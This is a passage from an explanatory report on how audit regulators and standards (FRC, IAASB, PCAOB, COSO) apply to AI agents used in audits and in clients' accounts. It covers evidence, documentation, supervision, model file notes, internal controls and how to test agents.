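Memory creates another problem, which the FRC doesn't specifically list among its reasons for recertification. If a firm certifies an agent in January and the agent saves a rule in February, such as the one about references ending in C, the agent is no longer quite the tool the firm tested. The firm could clear the memory after each audit, or test and approve new rules before the agent uses them.

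Firms that want to try less predictable tools can get some help from the regulator. RPC describes the FRC's Audit Tech and AI Sandbox as a way to test real uses with regulatory input. In July 2026, the FRC (2026) listed the sandbox among its initiatives to support innovation and help firms develop better systems.

### Criticism from the profession

Most of the published criticism comes from people in the profession who broadly welcome the guidance. *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, published on 6 May 2026 by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, collects three people's views.

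Daniel Clark, who chairs the board of ICAEW's Technology Faculty, found the three categories of risk useful but was disappointed that automation bias received only one paragraph. The guidance also mentions it briefly in several other places, including the parts on review and oversight. His objection still matters because firms may rely on human review to justify accepting more errors from a tool. Given the poor results in Anthropic's experiment, a firm that assumes its auditors will catch 80% of omissions should measure whether they do.

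Clark also wanted more advice on working with vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features of existing products. The guidance covers version control and third-party assurance but doesn't list questions to ask vendors. A firm could start by asking which model a feature uses, how much notice the firm will get before the model changes, and whether it can test the new version itself.

Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, thought the guidance should do more for smaller firms. It often refers to specialist technology and methodology teams, but small firms don't have these teams and depend heavily on outside providers. A small firm could reduce the testing it needs to do by choosing narrow uses where an auditor still checks the output against the source, as in the minutes example. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*, reported on 4 December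 that the FRC had since published two papers on proportionate quality management, the wider system that includes certification.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that some people had found it dense. He advised auditors to concentrate on the examples. He also said that no tool can give exactly the right output every time, because the possible inputs vary so much. For data analysis, he recommended using a rule-based tool alongside the AI.

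The Scottish professional body ICAS raised no objections. Its summary, *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026), mainly restates the FRC's position, including that responsibility stays with the human auditor.

### Early experiments at the Swiss Federal Audit Office

There is little public evidence yet about agents in real audits. The Swiss Federal Audit Office, which audits the federal administration, was still at the "early experiments" stage in April 2026, according to *Building a future digital audit workforce* by Willig and Schreyer (2026), who both work at the office.

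One recommended approach is to introduce an agent in stages. At first, it might have only one tool, such as a search of a document store, so that auditors can evaluate its summaries under controlled conditions. With a few more tools, it could extract figures from a document and compare them with a financial table. Later, it could use a chain of tools to analyse transactions, apply rules and prepare a summary for the auditor. The approach also includes approved tools, least privilege, logging and independent review.

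Adding tools to an agent one at a time would make certification easier. If the agent's results get worse after it receives a new tool, the firm can check that tool first. But each new tool can change how the agent uses the existing ones, so the firm should retest the whole agent, not just the new tool.

A diagram by Willig and Schreyer shows an agent narrowing 15,420 ledger entries to 127 anomalies and then to 23 high-risk entries for an auditor. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results. A real test would have to check whether the 23 entries deserve attention and whether any of the 15,397 entries the auditor never sees are risky.

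In a second article, *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, published in the third quarter of 2026, the same two auditors argue that public audit offices can no longer treat AI as a distant or experimental matter (Willig and Schreyer, 2026). They cite an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20 to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. These firms have a commercial interest in the technology, and their estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how they measure a contribution, because 30% of the working hours could produce much less than 30% of the evidence.

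### What the large firms have deployed

Large audit firms already use AI widely, but most of the uses they describe don't require an agent. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director, said when it published its guidance in March 2026 that AI adoption in audit was accelerating and that agentic AI was "expected to follow".

Jones and Highley (2026) reported in *AI*, a July 2026 article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, that the six largest UK audit firms had built AI into audit functions such as analysing large volumes of financial data, supporting risk assessments and finding patterns that may indicate fraud or error. They also described a growing gap between these firms and the rest of the market. In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* that PwC had been increasing its use of AI while taking care to control it.

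Jones and Highley say that AI improves audit quality as well as efficiency. To show this, a firm would have to publish results like those in the contract example: how many risky items its tool found, how many it missed, and how well auditors did without it. A list of the functions where a firm uses AI can't show whether its audits have improved.

Audit firms also have reasons to present their tools favourably. In November 2026 the FRC warned them not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell other services to clients (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*). In new guidance issued with the warning, the FRC doesn't ban AI, but cautions that sharing AI-derived insights with an audited company can threaten the auditor's independence (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). For example, an auditor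 whose tool recommends a new way to estimate bad debts might later have to judge an estimate based on that advice.

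## How auditing standards apply to work done with AI

Certification gives an audit firm grounds to trust a tool for one kind of work. On each audit, the auditors must also follow auditing standards, the rules for carrying out and recording an audit. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Many countries adopt them, and the UK does so with some changes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies with publicly traded securities, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

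The standards have no separate requirements for AI agents, so auditors have to work out how the general duties apply. Four of these duties matter most for work done with AI.

| Duty | International standard | US standard | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | ISA 500 | AS 1105 | Both in force; the IAASB is consulting on a new ISA 500 |
| Documentation | ISA 230 | AS 1215 | Both in force; the US time limit for assembling a file is now 14 days |
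| Supervision | ISA 220 (Revised) | AS 1201 | Both in force |
| Firm-wide quality management | ISQM 1 | QC 1000 | ISQM 1 in force; QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December |

### Evidence

ISA 500 and AS 1105 both require auditors to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable, and sufficient if there is enough of it, with a higher risk of misstatement requiring more.

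If an auditor asks a chatbot whether a lease has a break clause, the evidence is the lease, not the reply. When the reply cites clause 14, she can check it by reading that clause. But if the chatbot says there is no break clause, she has to read the whole lease or use a tool that the firm has tested for missed clauses.

When an agent performs a procedure, its output can be part of the evidence if the auditor has reason to rely on it. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that inspectors have found auditors inconsistent in checking whether the input to an automated procedure is relevant and reliable, whether the procedure works as designed, and whether the output serves its purpose.

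For example, a company might give its auditor a file of 9,600 sales totalling £18.4 million. An agent matches every sale to an order and a delivery record and finds only 12 exceptions. But the ledger shows sales of £20.1 million, so the file is missing £1.7 million of them. Both standards require auditors to establish that information from the company is accurate and complete enough to use, and here comparing the two totals would reveal the gap. In June 2024 the PCAOB also adopted amendments on electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as customers' orders. Auditors must consider whether the company could have altered this information. The PCAOB set the amendments to apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

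The auditor also has to decide what kind of procedure the agent performed. If the matching only helped her assess risk, she still needs other tests of sales. If it was itself a test of sales, she has to resolve the exceptions. The IAASB lists this classification as a growing difficulty because one automated procedure can serve both purposes.

Some audit regulators say auditors can't "unsee" what a procedure has shown them, even if a large number of exceptions tempts them to abandon the agent's results and test a small sample instead. The regulators are right, because 900 unexplained exceptions are information about the company's sales whatever method the auditor uses next.

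Exceptions can also point to a problem in entries that an AI tool didn't select. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an invented retailer whose auditors use AI to find unusual journals (entries in the ledger). The tool selects several because their values are uncommon for journals with the same description. The auditors find that these values are correct, so they check the similar journals that the tool didn't select and discover that the company had recorded the wrong description for them. The transactions turn out to be genuine, but the auditors would have missed the wrong descriptions if they had stopped after clearing the selected journals.

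They could follow this up because the tool showed which features made a journal unusual. The FRC accepts approximate explanations of how inputs influence outputs, and says the level of explanation should suit the tool's use. The IAASB has asked whether auditors must always understand a tool's internal logic or may sometimes evaluate only its outputs. A strict requirement to understand the logic would be very hard to meet for an agent built on a large language model, since the model's own explanations can be wrong.

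The revision of ISA 500 may settle some of this. The IAASB approved drafts of ISA 500 and two related standards in June 2026, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and published them on 5 August. The drafts include a new definition of audit evidence. The consultation on its website closes on 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

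### The experienced auditor

ISA 230 requires an engagement file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures and their results, the evidence, and the conclusions and main judgements on significant matters. The PCAOB's AS 1215 has a very similar test. Both standards require the file to identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and AS 1215 also requires it to show clearly that the work was done.

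The experienced auditor is a hypothetical reader who understands auditing and the company's industry but may know little about language models. Under both standards, the team's spoken explanations can clarify what is in the file but can't by themselves replace missing documentation.

The reader has to be able to understand the work but doesn't have to be able to rerun the agent and get identical output, which matters because an agent may take a different route each time. Keeping every record doesn't guarantee that the documentation meets the standard. A 4,000-line session log might contain every relevant fact and still leave the reader to work out what the team concluded and why.

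A firm can try the test before an inspector does by giving the file to an auditor from another office, who has no access to the agent, and asking her to explain what the team did and why the conclusion follows. If she can't do this without asking the team, the file needs more work.

When AI only advises, a person does the work and can usually describe it in a few lines, but when AI carries out the work, the audit file has to document steps that nobody on the team performed. ICAS's *IAASB's Technology Working Group publishes non-authoritative support material related to technology* summarises the IAASB's view that the requirements are the same for manual and automated techniques, although the considerations may differ.

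### Two model file notes

Both notes come from an invented audit of a wholesaler for the year ended 31 December 2026. In the first, an auditor uses a tool to summarise board minutes.

File note B4 records A. Shah's review of board minutes for matters that affect the risk assessment. She read the minutes of all 12 board meetings in 2026 and also used the firm's minutes tool (version 3.2, approved for this purpose) with its standard prompt. The tool's summary included a dispute with a landlord (14 May, item 6) but left out a guarantee given to a supplier (9 September, item 4), which she found in the minutes. She added both to the risk assessment at B7 and reported the omission to the central tools team. She concluded that the minutes contain no other matters that affect the assessment. The note is dated 18 January 2027, and M. Osei reviewed it on 21 January.

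In the second, an agent compares suppliers' statements with the company's purchase ledger.

> This test (file note D5, supplier statements) checked whether the ledger leaves out amounts owed to suppliers. M. Osei selected the 60 suppliers with the highest purchases in the year; D6 covers the others. The suppliers sent their statements directly to the firm. On 25 January 2027 she gave the firm's matching agent (version 2.1, approved for this purpose) the statements and a copy of the ledger, whose total of £4,218,600 agreed with the trial balance. The agent had no access to the company's own systems. Her instructions are at D5.1 and the agent's table of matches is at D5.2. The agent reported that 51 balances agreed and nine differed. Osei checked all nine differences against invoices, credit notes and bank records. Five were payments on their way to suppliers (£21,700), three were invoices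 missing from the ledger (£14,900), and one was a missing credit note (£1,800). The ledger therefore understates the amount owed by £13,100, which she added to the list of misstatements at A9. To check the agent's work, Osei compared 15 of the 51 agreed balances with the original statements. One differed by £54, which the agent had treated as rounding. She then used a spreadsheet to list every difference in the table and found four more. The five total £131, too little to affect the conclusion. The session log is in the central archive, reference 7731. Apart from the items above, the test found no missing amounts for these suppliers. Osei signed this note on 27 January 2027, and J. Lind, engagement partner, reviewed it on 1 February 2027.

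Shah's conclusion would stand without the tool, because she read all the minutes herself. Osei's depends on the agent, so in her note she has to show that the input was complete, identify the version of the agent she used, and describe how she checked its work. But if the agent had made a serious mistake in three of the 51 balances, a random check of 15 would have about a 34% chance of missing all three. Her conclusion therefore also depends on the firm's earlier tests of the agent, and the firm has to be able to produce them.

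### What belongs in the file

The FRC's 2025 guidance divides documentation between the engagement file and the firm's central records. A firm can document more centrally the more widely it uses a tool, but the engagement file should contain more the further a team has adapted the tool to that audit.

| Subject | In the engagement file | Kept centrally |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | A brief explanation and its purpose on this audit | How the firm developed it, and why it chose the model |
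| Version | The version the team used | When the firm approved and retired each version |
| Suitability | Why the tool suited this audit, and any approval specific to it | The criteria for using it, and the results of certification |
| Input | The data and prompts the team entered, any settings it changed, and how it ensured the data was complete and accurate | The source of the data the firm used to train or test the tool |
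| Output | How the team used it to reach a conclusion or plan more work | Training on how to interpret it and avoid automation bias |

A team may not need to record which version of a tool it used if the audit software allows only the latest approved version, because the firm can document that control centrally. For a tool from an outside supplier, the firm may have to rely on an independent assurance report instead of development records. If the supplier updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable.

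The guidance isn't prescriptive, and the FRC warns that too much documentation takes time that could be better used. When a team checks all of a research tool's output against the cited sources, it may need to record less about the tool. Tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methodology, may not need to be mentioned in the file. Under the experienced-auditor test, though, the chatbot belongs in the file if the reader needs to know about it to understand the basis for the audit report.

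Prompts fit this division fairly easily. A prompt from the firm's library can stay in the library as long as the file identifies the exact version. Osei wrote her own instructions, so they have to go in the file.

When auditors run an agent more than once, the FRC leaves them to judge whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the last. Suppose Osei ran the agent three times, and only the second run reported an unrecorded invoice for £160,000. ISA 230 and AS 1215 both require auditors to document information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter. She would have to record the second result and how she resolved the conflict, even if the invoice turned out to belong to another company. She would not need to record a run that stopped because her login expired.

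The 2025 guidance doesn't list session logs, and the FRC published it nine months before its guidance on agents. A reasonable approach is to ask what the reader would lose without the log. If the note and its attachments explain the work, the log can stay in an archive as support. If the log is the only evidence that a step took place, it is part of the audit documentation, wherever the firm stores it, and AS 1215 requires the firm to keep it for seven years. Anthropic keeps some transcripts for six years by default, which would be too short.

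Intermediate files need the same kind of judgement. The table of matches at D5.2 belongs in the audit file because the reported 51 agreements and nine differences come from it. Earlier drafts of the table usually don't, since the guidance in ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. However, an agent may label a file "draft" and then use it in a later step, so the team should go by how each file was used rather than its name.

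The IAASB reports that auditors want to know whether they have to keep a tool's input data, and whether they have to document every change to its parameters or only the final set. Until the IAASB answers, keeping a copy of the input data is safer, because a client can change its ledger after the audit.

### Fourteen days to assemble the file

In the United States, audit firms used to have 45 days after releasing the auditor's report to assemble the final file. The PCAOB cut this to 14 days when it adopted AS 1000, a standard on auditors' general responsibilities, in May 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

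The new limit first applied to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, but firms that audited 100 or fewer issuers (companies whose audits fall under PCAOB rules) had another year to comply. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the limit covers firms of every size, according to Hanzo's *Meeting the PCAOB's 14-Day Evidence Deadline*. For companies whose year ends in December, the largest firms therefore first had to meet the limit in early 2026, and smaller firms will first have to meet it in early 2027.

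If a firm releases its report on 26 February 2027, it has to complete the file by 12 March. Under the old rule, it would have had until 12 April. Guidance in the ISAs suggests a longer limit, ordinarily 60 days after the date of the report.

The 14 days are only for assembling the file. Auditors must complete the necessary procedures and obtain sufficient evidence before they release the report, so they can't use the time to have an agent fill a gap in the testing. After the deadline, they may add documents if they record the date, the reason and the name of the person who prepared them, but may not delete any.

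Using AI for advice adds little work here, because the auditor normally writes her note as she goes. An agent's records may be spread across several systems, some outside the firm. Hanzo, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for preserving such records, says that evidence from systems whose contents change is the hardest to preserve in the shorter time. A firm can easily check this with a trial export. The simplest remedy is for the firm to save the log and files when each run ends.

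### Supervision

The IAASB's *ISA 220 (Revised)* makes the engagement partner, the person in charge of the audit, responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. AS 1201 gives the partner a similar responsibility. According to the PCAOB (2024), the amendments that came with AS 1000 clarified that partners must exercise due professional care in supervision and review.

When AI is used for advice, these duties work much as they did before AI. Osei reviews Shah's note on the minutes and can ask her about it. It helps if Osei knows which mistakes the minutes tool tends to make, since the guidance in ISA 220 lists automation bias as an obstacle to professional scepticism.

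Execution needs more planning. AS 1201 requires supervisors to explain the work to team members, have them report significant issues and review what they produce. The standard addresses people, but a firm can apply the same steps to an agent:

1. Osei gives the agent its objective and limits in writing. She specifies the 60 suppliers, the date of the balances and the records it may read.
2. She sets control points. The agent has to stop if a statement is missing, if a difference exceeds £50,000 or if it can't read a document.
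3. She reviews whether the agent did the work, whether it achieved the objective and whether the results support her conclusion.

Under AS 1201, the amount of supervision depends partly on the risk of misstatement and on each person's knowledge and ability. For an AI agent, the best substitute for knowledge and ability is its record on similar work. A good record in matching statements does not justify light supervision when the agent estimates bad debts.

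The partner also has to supervise Osei's use of the agent. If Lind reads only the agent's report, two people are relying on the same work and nobody is checking it. He could choose two of the nine differences and trace them to the invoices himself. Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026), a summary of a report by the international forum of audit regulators, advises auditors to document evidence of their scepticism when they review AI-generated findings. Osei's record of the £54 difference is an example because it shows that she tested the agent's claim of agreement.

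### Firm-wide quality management

ISQM 1 and QC 1000 apply to the whole firm and require it to identify risks to audit quality, respond to them, monitor the results and evaluate its quality system every year. ISQM 1 also requires the firm to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it appropriately. Certification is one way to meet this requirement.

When AI is used for advice, the main risk may be tools the firm doesn't know about. The IAASB observes that audit teams can increasingly obtain or build their own tools, and argues that the same quality standards should apply to these. A firm therefore needs a short list of approved chatbots, rules on entering client data, and a quick way for teams to request new tools, because some teams will probably not ask if approval takes three months.

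A firm has more to manage after approval when an AI system carries out audit work than when it only gives advice. The firm has to control versions, review saved rules and detect faults that affect many audits at once. The IAASB heard at its 2025 roundtables on AI that firms were adopting tiered certification, ongoing monitoring and procedures for reporting odd behaviour, although adoption varied significantly between firms (*Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026).

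Small firms buy more of their technology from suppliers than large firms do, and those suppliers limit what they disclose about it. The IAASB understands that this makes the leaders of some small firms reluctant to buy tools at all, because they fear scrutiny by regulators.

The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. The standard was due to take effect on 15 December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it to 15 December 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The PCAOB's interim quality control standards remain in force until then.

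On 9 September 2026 the PCAOB released amendments to QC 1000, its quality control standard, meant to reduce the cost of compliance, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026). The amendments would let firms choose the date of their annual evaluation and keep quality control records for five years instead of seven. The PCAOB left the standard's effective date unchanged, but the amendments need the SEC's approval, which a firm should confirm before relying on them.

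The shorter retention period could cause problems for central records about AI. Suppose a file from March 2027 refers to the matching agent's certification, which the firm stores with its quality control records. If the firm deletes those records after five years, the certification will be missing for the last two years that the firm must keep the file. The firm should keep each central record for as long as any file depends on it.

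### Is an agent a tool, a team member or a specialist?

An agent can do work that a junior auditor used to do. Whether it counts as a colleague affects which duties apply.

| Possible status | Definition | Does an agent fit? | Duties that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A technological resource that the firm obtains or develops | Yes | The firm approves, maintains and monitors it; the people who use it answer for the results |
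| Team member | Partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures | No, because it is not an individual | The partner confirms its competence and independence, then directs, supervises and reviews it |
| Specialist | An individual or organisation with expertise outside accounting and auditing | No, because it is neither | The auditor evaluates its competence, capabilities and objectivity, then its methods, data and findings |

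The hardest question is whether an AI agent meets the definition of a team member. According to an IAASB fact sheet, the definition in ISA 220 includes "any other individuals who perform audit procedures", and an agent arguably performs them. But "individuals" ordinarily means people. The ethics code for accountants uses the same word, according to the IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Relating to the Definition of Engagement Team*. Many of the code's duties for team members would make little sense for software, since an agent can't own shares in a client or have a relative on the client's board.

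A supplier's staff could count as part of the audit team, because the ethics code includes individuals from an outside service provider who perform audit procedures. If the supplier only licenses an agent to the firm, its staff are not part of the team. But an engineer from the supplier who runs the agent on the client's ledger and decides which exceptions matter may be a member, and the independence rules could then apply to her.

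The specialist category is meant for people such as property valuers and actuaries. The definition in ISA 620 requires an individual or organisation, and the PCAOB's requires a person or firm, so an AI agent that values office buildings does not qualify, even though valuation is specialist work. An agent that matches invoices fails for the same reason, and also because matching invoices is accounting work. If a valuation company uses an agent, the company is the specialist, and the auditor should ask the company how it checked the agent's assumptions. Amendments to ISA 620 (IAASB, 2026) change the rules on outside experts for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

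An agent is therefore a tool under the current definitions. The IAASB's term, "AI-enabled technological tools", is consistent with this. Some suppliers describe agents differently. For example, Fieldguide's *Redefining the engagement team for a new era of audit and advisory* describes AI that stops being a tool and becomes part of how the work gets done, with agents alongside auditors in the engagement. This language doesn't change anyone's duties, even if it describes the working arrangement well.

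The practical advantage of calling an agent a tool is that a person has to sign for the work. If the file named the agent as the preparer, Osei could become only its reviewer, and nobody would be responsible for having done the test. The disadvantage is that the duties for tools developed around software that follows fixed instructions, such as a spreadsheet, whereas an agent can decide halfway through a test that 40 statements are enough. Firms should therefore classify an agent as a tool but apply the supervision duties for team members, including clear instructions, reporting of problems and review of the work.

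### Are the existing standards enough?

The IAASB discussed AI with 243 people, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics, at eight roundtables in the second half of 2025. It concluded that ISQM 1 and ISA 220 are "resilient" but that people need more practical help with tools that are opaque, change over time or give varying results. Participants expected AI agents to eventually coordinate whole audits, and considered human oversight non-negotiable.

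The argument for keeping the standards is that they describe what an audit has to achieve and leave the method open. The experienced-auditor test works for paper files, spreadsheets and agents. A detailed rule about the models of 2026 could be out of date before it took effect, whereas a board can revise guidance quickly. For that reason, the IAASB chose guidance for quality management. On 11 November 2026, it published an introduction and the first guide in its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*. Neither creates new requirements. It plans a guide on using and overseeing tools during an audit for April or May 2027, and a complete edition for July or August.

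Other bodies have also chosen to apply existing standards to AI. The FRC says it will assess firms only against the existing standards. South Africa's audit regulator issued a non-binding alert on applying them to generative AI (Acts Online, 2025, *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies*). In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, the US professional body, published a practice aid on AI, half of it about auditors' own use (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

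However, guidance can fail to settle a dispute. The IAASB published notes answering common questions about exceptions in automated tests, but some audit regulators objected that two of the notes could let auditors ignore the exceptions and switch to another method. Guidance can't override a standard or add a requirement to it, so the IAASB moved the question into its project to revise the standards on evidence. No standard explicitly requires auditors to consider whether a procedure needs technology, and the same project covers whether one should. In some audits, such as those of companies that trade crypto-assets, sufficient evidence may be very hard to get without technology.

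In the United States, PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis believes that AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood (2026), *PCAOB's Logothetis*). Firms that find the standards unclear have two ways to raise this with the PCAOB. In June 2026 it set up a process for firms to consult it, which *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process* (Hagy (2026)) described as a way to give more timely and consistent guidance. A firm could use this process to ask whether a particular session log counts as audit documentation. On 1 October the PCAOB updated its agendas for standards, research and rules after its first public consultation on them (Hagy (2026), *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). A firm could use this kind of consultation to argue for a general rule.

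Christina Ho, who now works at a company called Oath Verified, thinks the American Institute of CPAs should hear more from technology companies as standards evolve, according to *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026). When she was a member of the PCAOB's board, she led its Technology Innovation Alliance Working Group, which advised the board on emerging technology. Technology companies could explain, for example, which parts of a run their logs leave out. They also sell the tools, so standard-setters would need to check what they say.

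Existing standards seem to be enough for advisory use, because a person still gathers the evidence and can explain the work. For execution, guidance is a good way to address supervision, because methods are still changing and a firm can correct its approach on the next audit. A binding standard is better for record retention, because a firm that mistakenly deletes an agent's input data or session log may never be able to recover them.

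## When the audited company uses agents in its accounts

Auditors have no say over the AI tools in a client's accounts department, but they still have to judge whether the company's controls would catch a mistake by one of its agents. Bacudo reports that the American Institute of CPAs' practice aid advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI. This includes indirect reliance. If the sales team has an agent that agrees discounts with customers, the agent's decisions affect revenue even though no accountant uses it.

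### Internal control over financial reporting

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the process that gives a company reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. The definition in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing ICFR, includes keeping accurate records, receiving and spending money only as management has authorised, and preventing or promptly detecting misuse of the company's assets. Management evaluates ICFR every year, and at larger US-listed companies the auditor also gives an opinion on it. An SEC proposal would make more companies eligible for lighter requirements, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026).

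The auditor normally has to give an adverse opinion if there is a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement, even if none has happened yet. Under AS 2201, auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. A company could therefore have a material weakness after a year of correct entries by its agent, for example if anyone in the office could have rewritten the agent's instructions.

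Auditors call controls that act on individual transactions application controls. In the earlier invoice example, the payment system rejected any invoice that exceeded its order by more than £50. General IT controls support many applications at once. They cover access (who can use or alter a program), changes (who tests and approves a new version) and operations (whether scheduled jobs run completely, and only once). Without these controls, someone could raise the £50 limit to £5,000 for an afternoon and then change it back.

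### From explaining an entry to posting it

Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot whether to record a $9,000 roof repair as an expense or add it to the building's value. She reads the answer, checks the company's policy and posts the entry, and her supervisor reviews it. If an update makes the chatbot's answers worse, she or her supervisor can still catch a mistake.

The company then gives the model a login and lets it post repair costs by itself. The model's classifications now go straight into the accounts, so the general controls have to cover it too. Access controls must limit what its login can do and who can edit its prompt. Change controls must cover its version, prompt, tools and memory. Operations controls must deal with runs that stop halfway, because an agent that starts again from the beginning might post the same 30 repairs twice.

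The consultancy Uniqus offers a test for deciding which agents matter. According to Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), an agent falls within ICFR in any of these cases:

- It performs or supports a control, or produces information that a control relies on.
- It initiates, authorises or records a transaction.
- It changes relevant reference data, such as a supplier's bank details.
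- It can affect a significant account or disclosure.

The accountant's chatbot would usually fall outside ICFR. It would fall within ICFR if her supervisor began checking entries against the chatbot's summaries instead of the invoices.

Companies are also using AI for harder questions than repairs. O'Bannon (2026) reported in November, in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, that companies were using it for the estimates and judgements that external auditors review.

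### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Most US companies evaluate ICFR with a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations. Under AS 2201, auditors should use the same framework as management, so COSO's views affect both companies and their auditors. COSO published guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026).

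COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the five components of the COSO framework (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) to eight things that AI can do. It doesn't replace the framework or have the force of law. The examples below are invented, but the controls come from COSO.

| What the AI does | Example in an accounts department | One control COSO suggests |
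|---|---|---|
| Extracts data | Reads amounts from invoices | A person reviews fields in which the system has low confidence |
| Transforms data | Puts suppliers' statements into one format | Compare the data before and after |
| Processes transactions | Posts matched entries | Require several people to approve a change of settings |
| Runs a workflow | Gathers balances, reconciles them and assigns queries | Simulate a change to the route before using it |
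| Makes forecasts and judgements | Estimates bad debts | Compare forecasts with what happened |
| Monitors activity | Flags unusual entries | Give every rule that silences an alert an expiry date |
| Retrieves and summarises | Summarises an accounting standard | Require citations |
| Works with a person | Answers an accountant's question | Verify the answer before it enters official records |

The last two rows mostly describe advisory use, and the third and fourth are the clearest cases of execution. COSO sorts AI by what it does because product names change quickly, and one product can appear in several rows.

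The guidance treats a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. It tells companies to consider first whether they need generative AI, since ordinary automation is sometimes more reliable. If they do need it, they should control prompts and model versions as strictly as other system settings. For important uses, they should keep enough records for an investigation, such as the prompts, outputs, model version and settings.

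One of COSO's examples is an agent that posts a reconciliation entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person. The validation is essential because language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues point out. If a company checks 500 matches that the agent rated at least 99% certain and finds 30 wrong, the agent's accuracy is 94%, and the company should not let it post such matches unattended. COSO doesn't say what accuracy would be good enough.

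### Can auditors test an agent once?

Auditors often test an automated control with very few transactions. For a program that rejects invoices more than $50 above the order, an auditor might enter one invoice that is $40 over and one that is $60 over. If the program accepts the first and rejects the second, she doesn't need to test thousands more. Her argument has four premises:

1. The program treats every invoice of the same kind in the same way.
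2. Nobody has changed the program since she tested it.
3. The data and settings it uses, such as the order amounts and the $50 limit, are still correct.
4. The general controls over access, changes and operations work, which gives her reason to believe that the program and its settings have stayed the same.

AS 2201 accepts this reasoning for entirely automated controls, because they don't generally break down through human failure. It also lets auditors apply the reasoning in later years through what it calls benchmarking. The auditor first tests the control fully to set a baseline. In later years she can skip that test if she tests the general controls and finds them still effective, and verifies that the control itself hasn't changed. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 don't change these rules.

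The standard sets no fixed date for a new baseline. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, said three years was generally appropriate, with an earlier test if settings change significantly. It also advised against benchmarking in high-risk areas such as revenue.

The first premise doesn't hold for an agent that classifies repairs. An agent that classified 98% of repairs correctly would probably pass a single test, but it would misclassify about 40 of 2,000 repairs over a year. Reid and colleagues define reliability as consistent success over repeated trials, which one trial can't measure.

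Making the model give identical answers to identical inputs would not be enough either, because small changes in wording can alter its output. It might treat "roof works" and "partial roof replacement" differently even when they describe the same work. An auditor can read the $50 rule and see that there are two kinds of invoice to test, but nobody can list the kinds to test for a language model in the same way.

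Updates undermine the second premise. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially suitable for purchased software when changes are unlikely, such as when the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. But a vendor can still change a model that runs on its own computers. In one of COSO's cases, a vendor's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The customer restored the old version within 24 hours, but it monitored the tool quarterly, so the worse version could have run for weeks before anyone noticed.

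The third premise fails if the agent carries memory forward. AS 2201 gives the example of a program that calculates interest and depends on a table of rates. An agent depends on its memory in the same way, but it writes that memory itself. When it saves a rule, such as the one about references ending in C, it changes the control without going through the company's change controls.

#### How much of the argument a company can restore

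A company can use a fixed version of the model, stop the agent from writing to its memory, and require approval for every new prompt. The auditor then has evidence that the agent hasn't changed, at least until the vendor withdraws that version. The agent's behavior may still vary between runs.

Rule-based checks deal with some of that variation. For example, ordinary software could hold any repair above $5,000 until a person has confirmed its classification. The auditor can test this rule with a few transactions and benchmark it, which she can't do for the agent. But a misclassified repair of $4,000 would still get through, and a company with hundreds of those might have a material error.

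Repeated tests give an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. As with the clerk's samples, 299 randomly chosen repairs without a mistake would make the auditor 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of similar ones wrong. The result applies only to one version of the agent and one kind of document, so the company has to repeat the test when either changes.

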